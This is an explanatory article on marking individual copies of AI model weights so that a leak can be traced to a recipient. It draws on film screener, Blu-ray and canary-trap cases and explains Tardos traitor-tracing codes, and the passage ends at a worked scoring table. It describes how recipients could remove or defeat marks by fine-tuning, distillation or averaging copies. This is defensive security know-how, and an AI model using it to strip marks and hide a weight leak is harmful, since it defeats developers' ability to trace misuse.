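# Tracing leaked AI model weights to a recipient: individually marked copies and traitor-tracing codes

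## What marking each recipient's copy is meant to do

AI developers sometimes give the model itself to outsiders, such as licensees who run it on their own machines, commercial partners and academic researchers. To mark the copies, the distributor (the developer, or whoever issues copies for it) makes each recipient's copy slightly different and records who received which. If a copy later turns up on a file-sharing site, the distributor compares it with the records to find out who received it.

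### Weights, and why a leak is permanent

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) uses "weights" to mean every parameter that a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and they make up almost all of the model's file.

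According to RAND, a person who has stolen a model's weights file needs two other things to use the model. These are computing power and the architecture, the plan of layers into which the numbers fit, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. When RAND wrote, running a frontier model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments), while reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the file can therefore use the model without the developer's monitoring or terms of use.

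Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have leaked. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take copies down, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who saved the file can still post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot correct copies that other people hold, and those people can remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

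RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA and the Mistral model that circulated as Miqu. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. These findings are consistent only if "theft" excludes leaks by people who had received the file legitimately, which are the leaks that marking addresses.

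*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) gives two aims for this kind of marking: to deter people from passing models on, and to identify the source when somebody does. Identifying the source does not undo the leak, but the distributor can then refuse that recipient the next model, or sue. Deterrence is the more awkward aim because it works only on recipients who know that their copies differ, and knowing this gives them a reason to look for the differences.

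### Reading a mark, and what happens to it on the way

A distributor can read a mark in two ways. White-box reading recovers it from the weights. Black-box reading recovers it from the model's answers. The distributor sends the suspect model chosen inputs, called triggers, to which a marked copy gives prearranged answers. The distributor can use either method if the leaked file is posted on a public forum, but only black-box reading if the model is running behind a company's website.

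Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, say white-box marks have greater capacity and reliability but are often impractical, because someone exploiting a stolen model is unlikely to let others inspect its weights. Some schemes try to get around this by putting the same trigger mark in every copy, so that proof of ownership might persuade a court, for instance, to order access to the weights. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues object that a distributor cannot count on that access. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* instead makes the model's answers differ between recipients, so that the distributor can identify the source before seeing any weights.

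The leaked model is rarely the file that the distributor issued. Recipients commonly adapt a model before it resurfaces, and four kinds of change recur:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on additional data, usually to suit it to a particular task. It shifts many weights slightly.
- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and the numbers coarser.
- Pruning sets some of the weights, typically the smallest, to zero.
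- Distillation trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of the old one. The student has weights of its own, so a mark that exists only in the arrangement of the old weights has no route into it.

### Three questions about a leaked file

Suppose a developer issues a model to a hospital, a university laboratory and a software firm. All three copies carry the same ownership watermark, a hidden mark that shows whose model it is. Each copy also carries a recipient mark, a hidden identifier that no other copy has. The hospital's is 0110, the laboratory's is 1010 and the firm's is 0011. A string of symbols used this way is called a codeword, and the developer keeps a registry of which codeword and which file went to whom. A year later, somebody posts the model on a public forum.

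The developer can use the ownership watermark to show that the model is its own. To find out which recipient's copy it is, the developer reads the copy's mark, 1010, and looks it up in the registry, where it is assigned to the laboratory. Neither mark shows who leaked the copy. A doctoral student may have posted the file, an intruder may have taken it from the laboratory's server, or a technician at the developer may have kept a duplicate of the laboratory's copy. Telling these apart takes access logs and interviews.

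Sometimes the developer can establish only ownership. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, mark copies by reordering and rescaling the weights in ways that don't change the outputs. They concede that a recipient who knows the method can reorder and rescale the weights again without harming the model. The developer would then know that the copy was unauthorised, but not whose it was. *FedTracker* (2022), a scheme for federated learning (in which the recipients also help to train the model), deliberately separates the two tasks by giving every copy one global watermark for ownership and one local mark unique to the client. Tracing can still fail if a suspect model matches two clients' marks equally well, so the scheme takes steps to avoid such ties.

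*FedTracker* calls its local marks "fingerprints", a word with two conflicting meanings in this field. Older work on tracing films and documents used it for an identifier inserted into one copy, and *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still does. In work on proving who owns a neural network, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues note, it usually means a trait the model already has from its training. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues found one technique, planting secret trigger-and-response pairs, called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. They propose keeping "fingerprint" for inherent traits and "watermark" for anything inserted.

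A fingerprint, in Liu and colleagues' sense, relies on a model's inherent traits, which are the same in identical copies. It can therefore link a leaked file to a model but not, by itself, to a recipient. To make that second link possible, someone has to insert a different identifier into each copy. "Recipient mark" here means that identifier, whatever a given paper calls it.

### Who may leak, and whom a mark can point to

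The simplest case is a careless recipient, who leaves the file on an unprotected server and has no reason to tamper with the mark, though ordinary fine-tuning or quantisation may damage it. A defiant recipient publishes or sells the model on purpose and may first try to remove the mark. In both cases, if the mark can still be read, the name registered for it is that of the recipient responsible for the leak.

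If an employee of the recipient leaks the weights, the mark identifies only the employer. In April 2026, a group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people across the companies probably had access. The outsiders were reported to have reached a running model, not its weights. If the weights had been distributed to the same companies and one copy had leaked, a perfect mark would have identified which company received that copy, but the distributor would still have had to search among that company's staff and vendors.

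Theft can make the mark misleading. RAND lists 38 routes to stolen weights, including bribery, extortion, vendors with access, and spare copies guarded less well than the original. If the thief takes the file from a recipient, the mark identifies the victim, whose negligence, if any, may matter under the licence. If the thief takes the developer's unmarked master copy, there is no recipient mark to find, and the developer has to consider whether the file never had one or somebody removed it.

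Several recipients may also collude, forming a coalition that combines its copies to hide where the result came from. They usually average the weights, computing αA + (1−α)B from copies A and B, with α between 0 and 1. According to *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, under existing marking methods this produces a new model whose mark does not reliably match that of any participant. The attack requires no training data and hardly any computing. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that averaging two copies kept the model's accuracy high while wrecking the marks. They add that a single dishonest party could enrol under two names and combine its own two copies. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also considers an attacker who gathers several licensees' copies on a grey market, in which case the mark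 would point to licensees who may never have dealt with one another.

The distributor's own staff are the hardest case. They may hold the master copy, the marked copies and the registry at once, so one of them could leak the hospital's copy and the leak would be traced to the hospital. Much of the technical literature sets this possibility aside. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues, for example, assume that whoever inserts the marks is honest and trusted.

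### What a marking scheme has to achieve

Fernandez and colleagues require a mark to have utility, security and robustness. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues have a longer list that adds capacity, low error rates, efficiency and suitability for different kinds of model. For tracing a leak to a recipient, these can be reduced to six requirements.

The marked copy must behave like the original, or recipients will complain and the differences will reveal the mark. The strictest version of this requires functionally equivalent copies, whose weights differ but whose outputs are the same up to rounding. Black-box marks cannot meet that requirement because they work by changing some of the model's answers. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues warn that these marks can harm performance on the model's main task more than white-box marks do.

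Capacity means room for enough different codewords. Ten binary symbols can distinguish 1,024 recipients. Fernandez and colleagues show how a 32-layer model could carry 256 bits, enough for about 10⁷⁷ identifiers. The extra bits are useful because long codewords can lose symbols to damage and still remain distinct. They would also let a distributor give each department of a large recipient its own marked copy, which narrows the search for a leaking employee.

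Marks must survive the ordinary changes that recipients make for their own reasons, such as fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning. Liu and colleagues distinguish these from changes an adversary chooses to remove or forge a mark, and recommend that researchers report results for the two separately. A claim of robustness may cover only ordinary changes. For example, Fernandez and colleagues recovered every byte of their marks after pruning half the weights, but those marks offer no protection against a recipient who knows how they work.

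Marks must also resist pooling, because a mark that withstands anything one recipient does to one copy can still fail when two recipients average their copies. A traitor-tracing code helps meet this requirement. It is a set of codewords that lets the distributor identify at least one member of a coalition from the pooled copy, given an assumption about which symbols a coalition can produce (the marking assumption). The number of recipients can limit this protection. In the scheme for mixture-of-experts models (language models that divide their work among specialised sub-networks), adding licensees without enlarging the marks reduced the largest coalition that the owner could trace.

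False accusations must be few, where a false accusation means naming a recipient who did not leak. Chance alone can produce one, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If an unrelated model has probability *p* of matching one given recipient's codeword closely enough to trigger an accusation, then with *N* recipients the probability that it matches somebody's is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a million and there are a thousand recipients, the result is about one in a thousand. Fernandez and colleagues include the same correction in their test. The formula accounts for coincidence but does not account for theft or deliberate framing, which need a different kind of evidence.

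A scheme can also miss many leakers without accusing anyone falsely. In a test with 40 participants, *ZK-Trace* (2026), a tracing scheme for networks that monitor interference with satellite navigation, traced every coalition of two or three. It traced 70 per cent of the coalitions of five on navigation data and 20 per cent on a standard set of images, and it accused no innocent party in any of these cases. Missing a leaker is better than accusing an innocent recipient, since it leaves the distributor no worse off than it would be without marks. But the lack of false accusations is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the paper's test of colluders who steer the result, the simulated attackers pushed the mark towards their own majority and did not tune the model to imitate a chosen victim.

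Finally, marking each copy must take little computation, because the distributor has to make one for every recipient. Fernandez and colleagues marked a model of seven billion weights in under eight seconds, and one of 70 billion in 17 seconds to two minutes, depending on the method. Schemes that train or fine-tune each copy have to repeat that work for every recipient. Reading the marks also takes computing time if they are white-box, or queries to the model if they are black-box.

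Before issuing any copies, the distributor chooses the codewords, writes them into the copies, and attacks those copies as a recipient or a coalition might. Testing comes first because a leak cannot be undone, and any weakness found later will already be in the copies recipients hold. The distributor records each codeword and file in the registry as the copy goes out. When a suspect model appears, the distributor obtains the file or queries the service, reads whatever remains of the mark, and compares it with the registry before deciding whether the evidence is good enough to name anyone.

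## What film screeners, disc players and canary traps show

Film studios, makers of disc players and some employers were marking individual copies long before AI developers had weights worth protecting. Some of those copies leaked, so there is a record of whom the mark pointed to, what consequences that person faced, and whether the leaks stopped.

### Oscar screeners and the Caridi case

A screener is an advance copy of a film for critics and awards voters. Members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who vote on the Oscars, used to receive dozens a year, often before the films were on sale. In 2003 the major studios' trade association tried to ban screeners because it was worried about piracy. It backed down after film-makers protested, according to Techdirt's *The Oscars Ends DVD Screeners For Reasons Other Than Piracy* (2020). That season, members who had signed a contract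 not to share their screeners received them on videotape, and many of the tapes carried a new digital watermark that differed from tape to tape.

By January 2004 pirates had posted seven of the nominated films online. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2004), the watermarks on all seven led to one recipient, the actor Carmine Caridi. He admitted sending his screeners to Russell Sprague, an acquaintance in Illinois, who digitised the tapes and made DVDs. The FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) reports that Caridi sent about 60 films a year for at least three years. Sprague supplied the courier boxes and labels, according to an FBI affidavit described in Backstage's *FBI Arrests Man in Oscar Screener Case*.

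The mark led the FBI only to Caridi. Sprague was not an Academy member, so no list of recipients would have included him, and Caridi confirmed where the tapes had gone. A misread mark was unlikely because seven films pointed to the same man. A thief with regular access to Caridi's post would have left the same pattern, but Caridi's admission ruled that out.

The Academy expelled Caridi in February 2004, the first time it had expelled anyone. Prosecutors never charged him. Warner Bros. sued him, and the judge ruled against him by default when he did not respond, as Today reported. Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004) gives the damages as $300,000, the statutory maximum of $150,000 for each of two films. With what he owed Columbia Pictures, the total was more than $600,000, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *Former Academy Member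 Fined $600K* (2004). Caridi said that Sprague had put the films online without his knowledge. Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement, which carried up to three years in prison, and died before his sentencing. Because Caridi defaulted and Sprague pleaded guilty, no court had to decide in either case how reliable the watermark was.

The mark made it possible to identify and punish the leaker, but it did not stop copies from spreading. Warner Bros. said that Caridi's screener and two camcorder recordings were the masters for pirate discs in more than 21 countries.

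Investigators solved another leak that winter, apparently without using a mark. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Named in Federal Copyright Infringement Charges* (2004) describes how they traced pirated copies of *Kill Bill* and *The Passion of the Christ* to employees of Lightning Dubbs, which duplicated tapes for film companies and was the only outside company that had copied *Kill Bill*. Delivery records were enough because few people had handled the film. The same records for an Oscar screener would have left thousands of suspects.

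A copy can also pass through several people before it appears online. In 2005 an employee took *Star Wars: Episode III* from a post-production facility and lent it to a friend. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Charged with Copyright Infringement for Distributing Latest Star Wars Movie* (2005), the copy changed hands four more times before the last person uploaded it, the day before the film opened in cinemas. A recipient mark on that copy would have identified the facility, five handovers away from the uploader.

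### Whether screener leaks stopped

Screener leaks continued for years. In September 2005, less than a year after the judgment against Caridi, prosecutors charged another recipient with giving a friend his screener of *Million Dollar Baby*. The share of Oscar-nominated films with a leaked screener did eventually fall, from a peak of 89 per cent in 2003 and 2004 to 38 per cent by nomination day in 2011, according to Andy Baio, a technologist who tracks these leaks. Baio wrote in *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* that watermarks and prosecutions had "almost certainly contributed to the decline".

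Pirates also changed their sources. By 2015, Baio was describing leaks from anywhere between the mastering studio and the mailroom, in a passage quoted in Six Colors' *Pirating the 2015 Oscars*. These copies were of better quality than screeners, and the studios might find their source much harder to trace. Marks on the voters' copies could not trace these leaks. The BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy* (2017) noted that screeners also still leaked every year, although they usually carried watermarks.

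Before the 2022 Oscars, only 9 per cent of nominated films had a leaked screener, but high-quality copies from other sources were online for 88 per cent. TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* attributes the decline in screener leaks mostly to streaming premieres and shorter gaps between cinema and home release. A pirate who can copy a film from a streaming service on its first day has little use for a screener. Later that year, screener leaks almost stopped, which coincided with enforcement against EVO, a piracy group known for screeners. TorrentFreak has since reported two new screener leaks within minutes of each other. Marks probably deterred some voters from leaking their copies, but the falling leak rate is poor evidence of how many, because so much else was changing.

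Marks on voters' copies do not solve the problem of careless insiders. Van der Sar (2025), in *‘Leaked’ Prerelease Films Were Shared on Vimeo by Industry Insiders*, reports that people in the industry had put several leaked films on Vimeo, where they were publicly accessible for weeks or months.

Under the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2024) rules, digital screeners now reach voters through the Academy's streaming platform or an approved mailing house. Akamai (2020) and three other companies added forensic watermarking to the platform in June 2020. For the 96th awards, the Academy charged $20,000 to host a film with an invisible platform watermark, and $5,000 more for a mark specific to each viewer. The basic mark is presumably closer to an ownership watermark than to a recipient mark. Twenty years after the Caridi case, a studio could still decide that tracing individual voters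 was not worth the extra fee.

### Marks in cinemas and in streamed video

Camcorders in cinemas were another large source of pirated films, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Guilty Plea to New Federal Law Prohibiting Camcording Films* (2005) pointed out. Digital cinema equipment therefore adds a hidden mark while the film is playing. The major studios' common specification calls for a mark of at least 35 bits. Nineteen bits identify the equipment, which allows for 524,288 locations, and sixteen give the time in 15-minute steps, enough to cover a year.

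A camcorder recording can thus lead a studio to one auditorium and one showing. The "recipient" identified is the cinema, which may have known nothing about the person filming, but the studio can still ask it to be more vigilant. *Theater* later became a label for a new type of high-quality leak, and *Mysterious “Theater” Rips Cause Excitement in Piracy Circles* raises the possibility that pirates were copying the digital files that cinemas receive. Because the mark is added during playback, a file that someone decrypts and copies without playing it through the projection system won't contain it.

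Encoding a separate copy of a film for each of a streaming service's several million viewers would cost far too much, so the service encodes two versions and mixes them. Streamed video already consists of short segments that the player requests one after another. Giladi, of the American cable company Comcast, describes how the service makes two variants, A and B, of some segments. The variants look identical but carry different hidden bits. Each viewing session gets its own sequence, such as ABBAB, and the mark remains readable after repeated camcording, filtering and re-encoding.

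Suppose the service does this with 20 segments. It stores 40 segments instead of 20, twice as much. A viewer receives either A or B at each of the 20 positions, so the number of possible sequences is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

A twenty-first segment would double the number of possible sequences and add only two items to the store. A short clip, however, contains only part of the sequence. If the investigator can read 12 of the 20 positions, 2⁸ = 256 sequences still fit. Fora Soft, a video software company, says marks are typically 30 to 64 bits long, and estimates that reading a 32-bit mark in two-second segments requires a clip of about 96 seconds. Duplicating only the two highest picture qualities increases storage to about 1.6 or 1.7 times the original, rather than doubling it.

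Two viewers who compare their streams can find the segments that differ and switch between them, producing a sequence that the service gave to neither. If the service had already issued all 1,048,576 sequences, the spliced one would exactly match a third viewer's. Traitor-tracing codes address this problem by leaving most of the possible sequences unused.

The method is now an industry standard, published as a specification by DASH-IF, an association of streaming companies, through the European standards body ETSI. In that design, every sensitive step takes place in the delivery network, out of reach of the viewer's device. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, added two-variant marking to its live video service in September 2026 (AWS, 2026). The encoder produces the A and B streams, and the delivery network chooses between them. If a live football match is leaked, quick identification can also let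 the service cut off the offending session while the match is still on. These examples suggest that companies think the method is worth having, but they are weaker evidence that it works than a record of leakers caught would be.

### Sequence keys on Blu-ray discs

Films on disc allow even less variation, since every buyer gets the same pressing. AACS, the copy protection used by Blu-ray and the defunct HD DVD, varies the keys in the players instead. The film on the disc is encrypted, and each player decrypts it using secret keys from the AACS licensing authority.

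A pirate who extracts a player's keys can build and sell clone players, but the authority can obtain a clone and test which keys it holds. A more careful pirate publishes only the decrypted film, so the authority has no device to test. According to Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu's *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts*, this defeats any tracing method that has to interact with the pirate's decoder. AACS contained the only scheme they knew of that addressed this attack.

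That scheme relies on sequence keys, which the authority assigns to each player, preferably at manufacture (Jin, Lotspiech and Nin, 2007, *Renewable traitor tracing*). The disc holds several variants of certain stretches of the film, each encrypted under a different key. Each player can decrypt only one variant of each stretch, so two players show the same story through different combinations of variants. The same is true of two streaming viewers, but on a disc the player's keys determine the combination, rather than the network. When a decrypted film appears online, its variants narrow down which player it came from. One film may fit many players, but a pirate who keeps publishing from the same player leaves fewer candidates each time.

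The authority can then stop compromised keys from working by adding a block of data, the sequence key block, to new discs. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu think this step is essential and say that merely tracing such leaks "is of little use".

The authority was slow to use the system's tracing features. Freedom to Tinker (2007), a blog by computer scientists at Princeton, observed in January 2007 that sequence keys did not yet seem to matter. Soon afterwards a hacker called Arnezami published a processing key, an intermediate key that players compute while unlocking a disc. It worked on every existing disc because they all used the same set of processing keys. Princeton CITP's *AACS* pointed out that the authority could have varied the set from disc to disc. Arnezami would then have had to publish many keys, and each one would have narrowed down which player he was using.

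The original design was also slow, and tracing could take tens of years. A later version of AACS adopted a redesign that cut this to hours.

Revoking keys also affected people who had done nothing wrong. In 2007 the authority deactivated the keys of InterVideo's software player after hackers broke it. InterVideo's owner, Corel, told customers to install a free patch or lose the ability to play high-definition discs (Fox News, 2015). The revocation protected new discs but not those already sold. This is good evidence that an authority can contain a leak of keys, but not that sequence keys found the leak, since they had apparently played no part by then. Even a perfect trace would have identified only the player, not the person who broke into it.

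### Canary traps and printer dots

A canary trap gives each reader of a document a slightly different version, so that a published copy or quotation can be traced to one reader. The versions may differ in spacing, punctuation, wording or a planted fact.

Tesla's is the best-known corporate example, although the evidence for it is mixed. In 2008 a Silicon Valley blog published an insider's letter saying that the company had only about $9 million in cash, and an employee apologised four days later. Elon Musk has said that the company sent everyone what looked like the same email, with either one or two spaces between sentences. The Intercept (2022) calculated that nine sentences would allow up to 512 versions, more than enough for a staff of under 400, but it also found conflicting accounts of the investigation. In Ashlee Vance's biography, Musk retypes the letter, prints it and searches the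 printer logs for a document of similar size. Two news outlets wrote that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier. Someone evidently identified the employee, but it is uncertain whether they used a marked email. Musk said that those caught "were invited to further their career elsewhere", according to NDTV, and that he was too busy to sue.

A second Tesla trap, in 2009, failed. Each employee reportedly received an email with slightly different wording, such as "I am" in one copy and "I'm" in another. The company's general counsel then forwarded his own copy to the whole staff, so employees could compare two versions and see that they differed, or leak his copy instead of their own.

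The Intercept also explains that retyping a document removes marks in the spacing or font but leaves marks in the wording. It adds that someone with several copies can find the wording marks by comparing them, and that a reporter who paraphrases without quoting may avoid the marks. For a model, the closest equivalent of retyping is distillation.

The lyrics website Genius suspected Google of copying its pages, so it alternated straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "red-handed" in Morse code. The pattern then turned up in Google's search results. Every visitor to Genius saw the same apostrophes, so this was an ownership watermark rather than a canary trap. That was sufficient because Genius only needed to know whether Google had copied its text.

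Many colour laser printers print a grid of faint yellow dots that encodes the printer's serial number and often the date and time. An investigator still needs to know who was printing. In 2017 a news site published a scan of a classified report by the US National Security Agency, and readers soon found the dots on it. The FBI's account to the court, however, relied on access records. Six people had printed the report, and one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site. The logs were enough to make the case, though the dots could have corroborated it. Winner was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

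### What carries over to model weights, and what does not

The basic arrangement transfers well to AI models. A developer can issue distinct copies, keep a registry, and have recipients sign an agreement before they get anything. In the Caridi case, the agreement mattered at least as much as the watermark, because it gave the Academy grounds to expel a man whom prosecutors never charged. A developer could also adapt the two-variant method by making two interchangeable versions of each of 20 parts of a model, enough to assemble about a million different copies with twice the storage. But every combination would have to work, which is harder to ensure than with film because each layer of a network depends on the output of the one before.

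Warning recipients is still worthwhile, but the 2009 email suggests that a developer can tell licensees their copies differ without telling them where, and should assume that some will compare copies. Licensees can do this more easily than streaming viewers because they have the entire file and can subtract one copy from another. A streaming viewer receives a film piece by piece from a network that chooses, out of sight, which version of each piece to send.

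Some screener leaks moved upstream of the recipients, and model weights could likewise leak from the developer's own premises. Internal copies therefore need marks and access logs too. The Lightning Dubbs and Winner cases suggest that the logs may identify the leaker before the marks do.

The comparison with screeners is less reassuring about how long a leak matters. A screener is most valuable in the weeks before the film goes on sale, and hardly anyone wants it afterward. A model also loses value as better ones appear, but in the meantime people can fine-tune it, merge it with other models and build products on it, and the results can keep circulating even when few people still want the original file.

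Those alterations also threaten the mark in a way that film piracy seldom does. A pirate wants the picture to look as it did in the cinema, and a watermark survives largely because anything that damages it badly enough tends to spoil the film as well. Someone who takes a model wants its abilities, which many different sets of weights can provide, so a leaker can change every number in the file and lose very little of what the model can do.

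The AACS authority could lock a compromised player out of future discs, and a streaming service can end a session, but a developer has no similar way to cut off a leaked model, which runs without any key. Studios also sent the same voters dozens of films a year, which is how seven marks pointed to Caridi. A developer with only a handful of releases may have to decide whom to name based on a single mark.

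## Choosing identifiers that survive recipients pooling their copies

A distributor with 1,000 recipients could number them and write each recipient's number into their copy using ten binary symbols. These serial numbers identify a recipient who leaks alone, but they fail when two recipients compare and mix their copies, as two streaming viewers can.

Suppose the hospital and the university laboratory, whose codewords are 0110 and 1010, compare their copies. They find differences at the first and second positions, but can't tell that anything is hidden at the third and fourth, where their copies are the same. By taking the first position from one copy and the second from the other, they can produce a copy marked 0010 or 1110. If the developer issued 1110 to an insurance company, a copy with that mark will be traced to the insurer. If the developer never issued 1110, the mark will match no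 one in the registry.

Two ten-symbol serial numbers typically differ in about five positions, so two recipients who pool their copies can make 30 strings that belong to neither of them. With 1,000 recipients, nearly all of those strings will belong to somebody innocent. The distributor needs much longer codewords, chosen so that a mixture still resembles the codeword of somebody who helped to make it.

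### Keys for pay television

Cryptographers first studied traitor tracing for pay television, where a company broadcasts encrypted programmes and each subscriber's decoder holds the keys to unlock them (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994, *Tracing Traitors*). A dishonest subscriber (a "traitor") can copy those keys into pirate decoders and sell them. If all subscribers have the same keys, a seized pirate decoder doesn't help find the traitor. Giving each subscriber a completely different key makes tracing easy, but the company then has to encrypt the programme's key once for every subscriber and broadcast all the results.

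The compromise is to give subscribers overlapping sets of keys. Naor and Pinkas's *Threshold Traitor Tracing* describes a version in which the company arranges its keys in a grid and secretly gives each subscriber one random key from every row. Several traitors can build a decoder from a mixture of their keys. For each key in the decoder, the company gives a mark to every subscriber who holds it. If there are at most *k* traitors, at least one of them must have supplied 1/*k* or more of the keys. With 4*k* keys in each row, an innocent subscriber holds any particular key with probability 1/(4*k*), and so collects, on average, at most a quarter as many marks as that traitor. The company accuses the subscriber with the most marks, who is very unlikely to be innocent if there are enough rows.

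The allocation of keys to subscribers has to stay secret, because traitors who knew which keys an innocent subscriber held could frame that subscriber by choosing the same keys from their own sets.

Protecting against large coalitions added a lot of data to the broadcast. For a million subscribers and up to 1,000 traitors, Naor and Pinkas calculated that the best of the original schemes gave each subscriber only 496 keys but added more than 21 million encrypted keys to the broadcast. They cut the addition to 4,000 encrypted keys by ignoring decoders that work less than three-quarters of the time, although each subscriber then needed 53,000 keys. The later journal article *Tracing traitors* (2000) justifies this by arguing that few people want a decoder that unlocks only a small part of the broadcast.

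Tracing leaks through decryption keys depends on pirates selling the keys and not the programmes they unlock. Naor and Pinkas thought this was a reasonable assumption for television, because running a pirate broadcasting station is costly and risky. A leaked model runs without a key, so the identifier has to be in the weights themselves.

### The marking assumption, and why certainty is impossible

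In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (1998, first presented in 1995), Boneh and Shaw treat each copy of a document, film or program as carrying a string of marks, each with one of two values. They assume that where every member of a coalition has the same value, the pooled copy will have it too, because the members can't find that mark by comparing their copies. Where their values differ, they can choose either. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that this "marking assumption" may not hold when people merge copies of a neural network or train them further, but every code described here starts from it.

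In a frameproof code, no coalition up to some size can produce the codeword of a recipient outside it. The simplest such code has one position for each recipient. Recipient 17 has a 1 at position 17 and 0s everywhere else. A coalition without recipient 17 has only 0s at that position and can't write a 1 there, so it can't frame that recipient. But any two recipients can compare their copies, find their own 1s and replace both with 0s. The resulting string of zeros matches nobody, so the code protects innocent recipients but doesn't identify the guilty ones.

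Boneh and Shaw proved that if there are at least three recipients and any two may collude, no code of this kind can guarantee both that a culprit is identified and that no innocent recipient is accused. Suppose the hospital's codeword is 0110, the laboratory's is 1010 and the software firm's is 0011. Taking the most common symbol at each position gives 0010, which any two of them can make. The hospital and the laboratory, for example, share the 1 and the 0 at the third and fourth positions, and can choose either symbol at the first two, where their copies differ. If the developer accuses any one of the three, the culprits may have been the other two.

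The argument works for any three binary codewords, however long. Where two of the three recipients have the same symbol, that symbol is the majority, so every pair can produce the majority string without breaking the marking assumption. A distributor therefore has to accept some probability of error and make it small.

Boneh and Shaw made identifiers that survive pooling by hiding the arrangement of the marks. Their basic code for four recipients starts with the codewords 111, 011, 001 and 000. The distributor repeats each of the three columns, say, 100 times, then shuffles all 300 positions into a secret order that is the same in every copy. Only the second recipient has different symbols in the first and second columns. A coalition without that recipient can't tell the positions from those two columns apart, so whatever it does, it will leave about as many 1s in the first column's 100 positions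 as in the second's. If the distributor finds 30 in one set and 80 in the other, the second recipient almost certainly took part.

To serve many recipients, Boneh and Shaw used blocks like this inside a larger code, and the length grew quickly. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, give it as proportional to

*c*⁴ × ln(*n*/ε) × ln(1/ε),

where *c* is the largest coalition the code must withstand, *n* is the number of recipients and ε is the accepted probability of accusing anyone innocent. Doubling the coalition makes the code 16 times as long.

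### How a Tardos code works

In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, Tardos (2003) reduced the code length to roughly the square root of Boneh and Shaw's by making almost everything random. The distributor follows four steps.

1. For each position, draw a secret bias *p*, the probability that a recipient will get a 1 there.
2. For each recipient, draw a symbol at every position according to that position's bias. These symbols are the recipient's codeword.
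3. When a copy leaks, read the string in it and score every recipient in the registry against that string.
4. Accuse everyone whose score is above a threshold set in advance.

Tardos's method concentrates the biases near 0 and 1. It is equivalent to picking an angle *r* at random between 0 and 90 degrees, leaving out a sliver at each end, and taking *p* = sin² *r*. About 41 per cent of the biases then fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20 per cent if they were evenly spread. At most of those positions, nearly all recipients have the same symbol and a few have a rare one.

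The score takes account of this rarity. Tardos counted only the positions where the leaked copy had a 1. Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007), in *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes*, made the score symmetric, so that 0s count as well. If *p* is now the bias of whichever symbol appears in the leaked copy, each recipient receives

- +√((1 − *p*)/*p*) for having the same symbol, or
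- −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for having a different one.

If only a tenth of recipients have the recovered symbol, *p* is 0.1. A match adds 3 and a mismatch subtracts only 0.33, because most innocent recipients would not match. If half of recipients have it, the score goes up or down by 1. If nine-tenths have it, a match adds only 0.33, but a mismatch subtracts 3, because a recipient who lacks such a common symbol is less likely to have supplied it.

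These amounts average to zero for an innocent recipient at every bias. At *p* = 0.1, for example, the recipient gains 3 a tenth of the time and loses 0.33 the rest of the time. The average squared change is always 1, so after *m* positions an innocent recipient's score has a standard deviation of √*m*.

### Two colluders and an innocent firm

In this example, the hospital and the laboratory pool their copies, and the software firm is not involved. The code has six positions. The two pooled copies differ at positions 3, 4 and 5, and the colluders use the hospital's symbol at position 3 and the laboratory's at positions 4 and 5. They don't know any of the biases.

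| Position | Bias towards 1 | Hospital | Laboratory | Firm | Leaked copy | Hospital's score | Laboratory's score | Firm's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +2 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
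| Total | | | | | | 0.67 | 3.17 | 0.67 |

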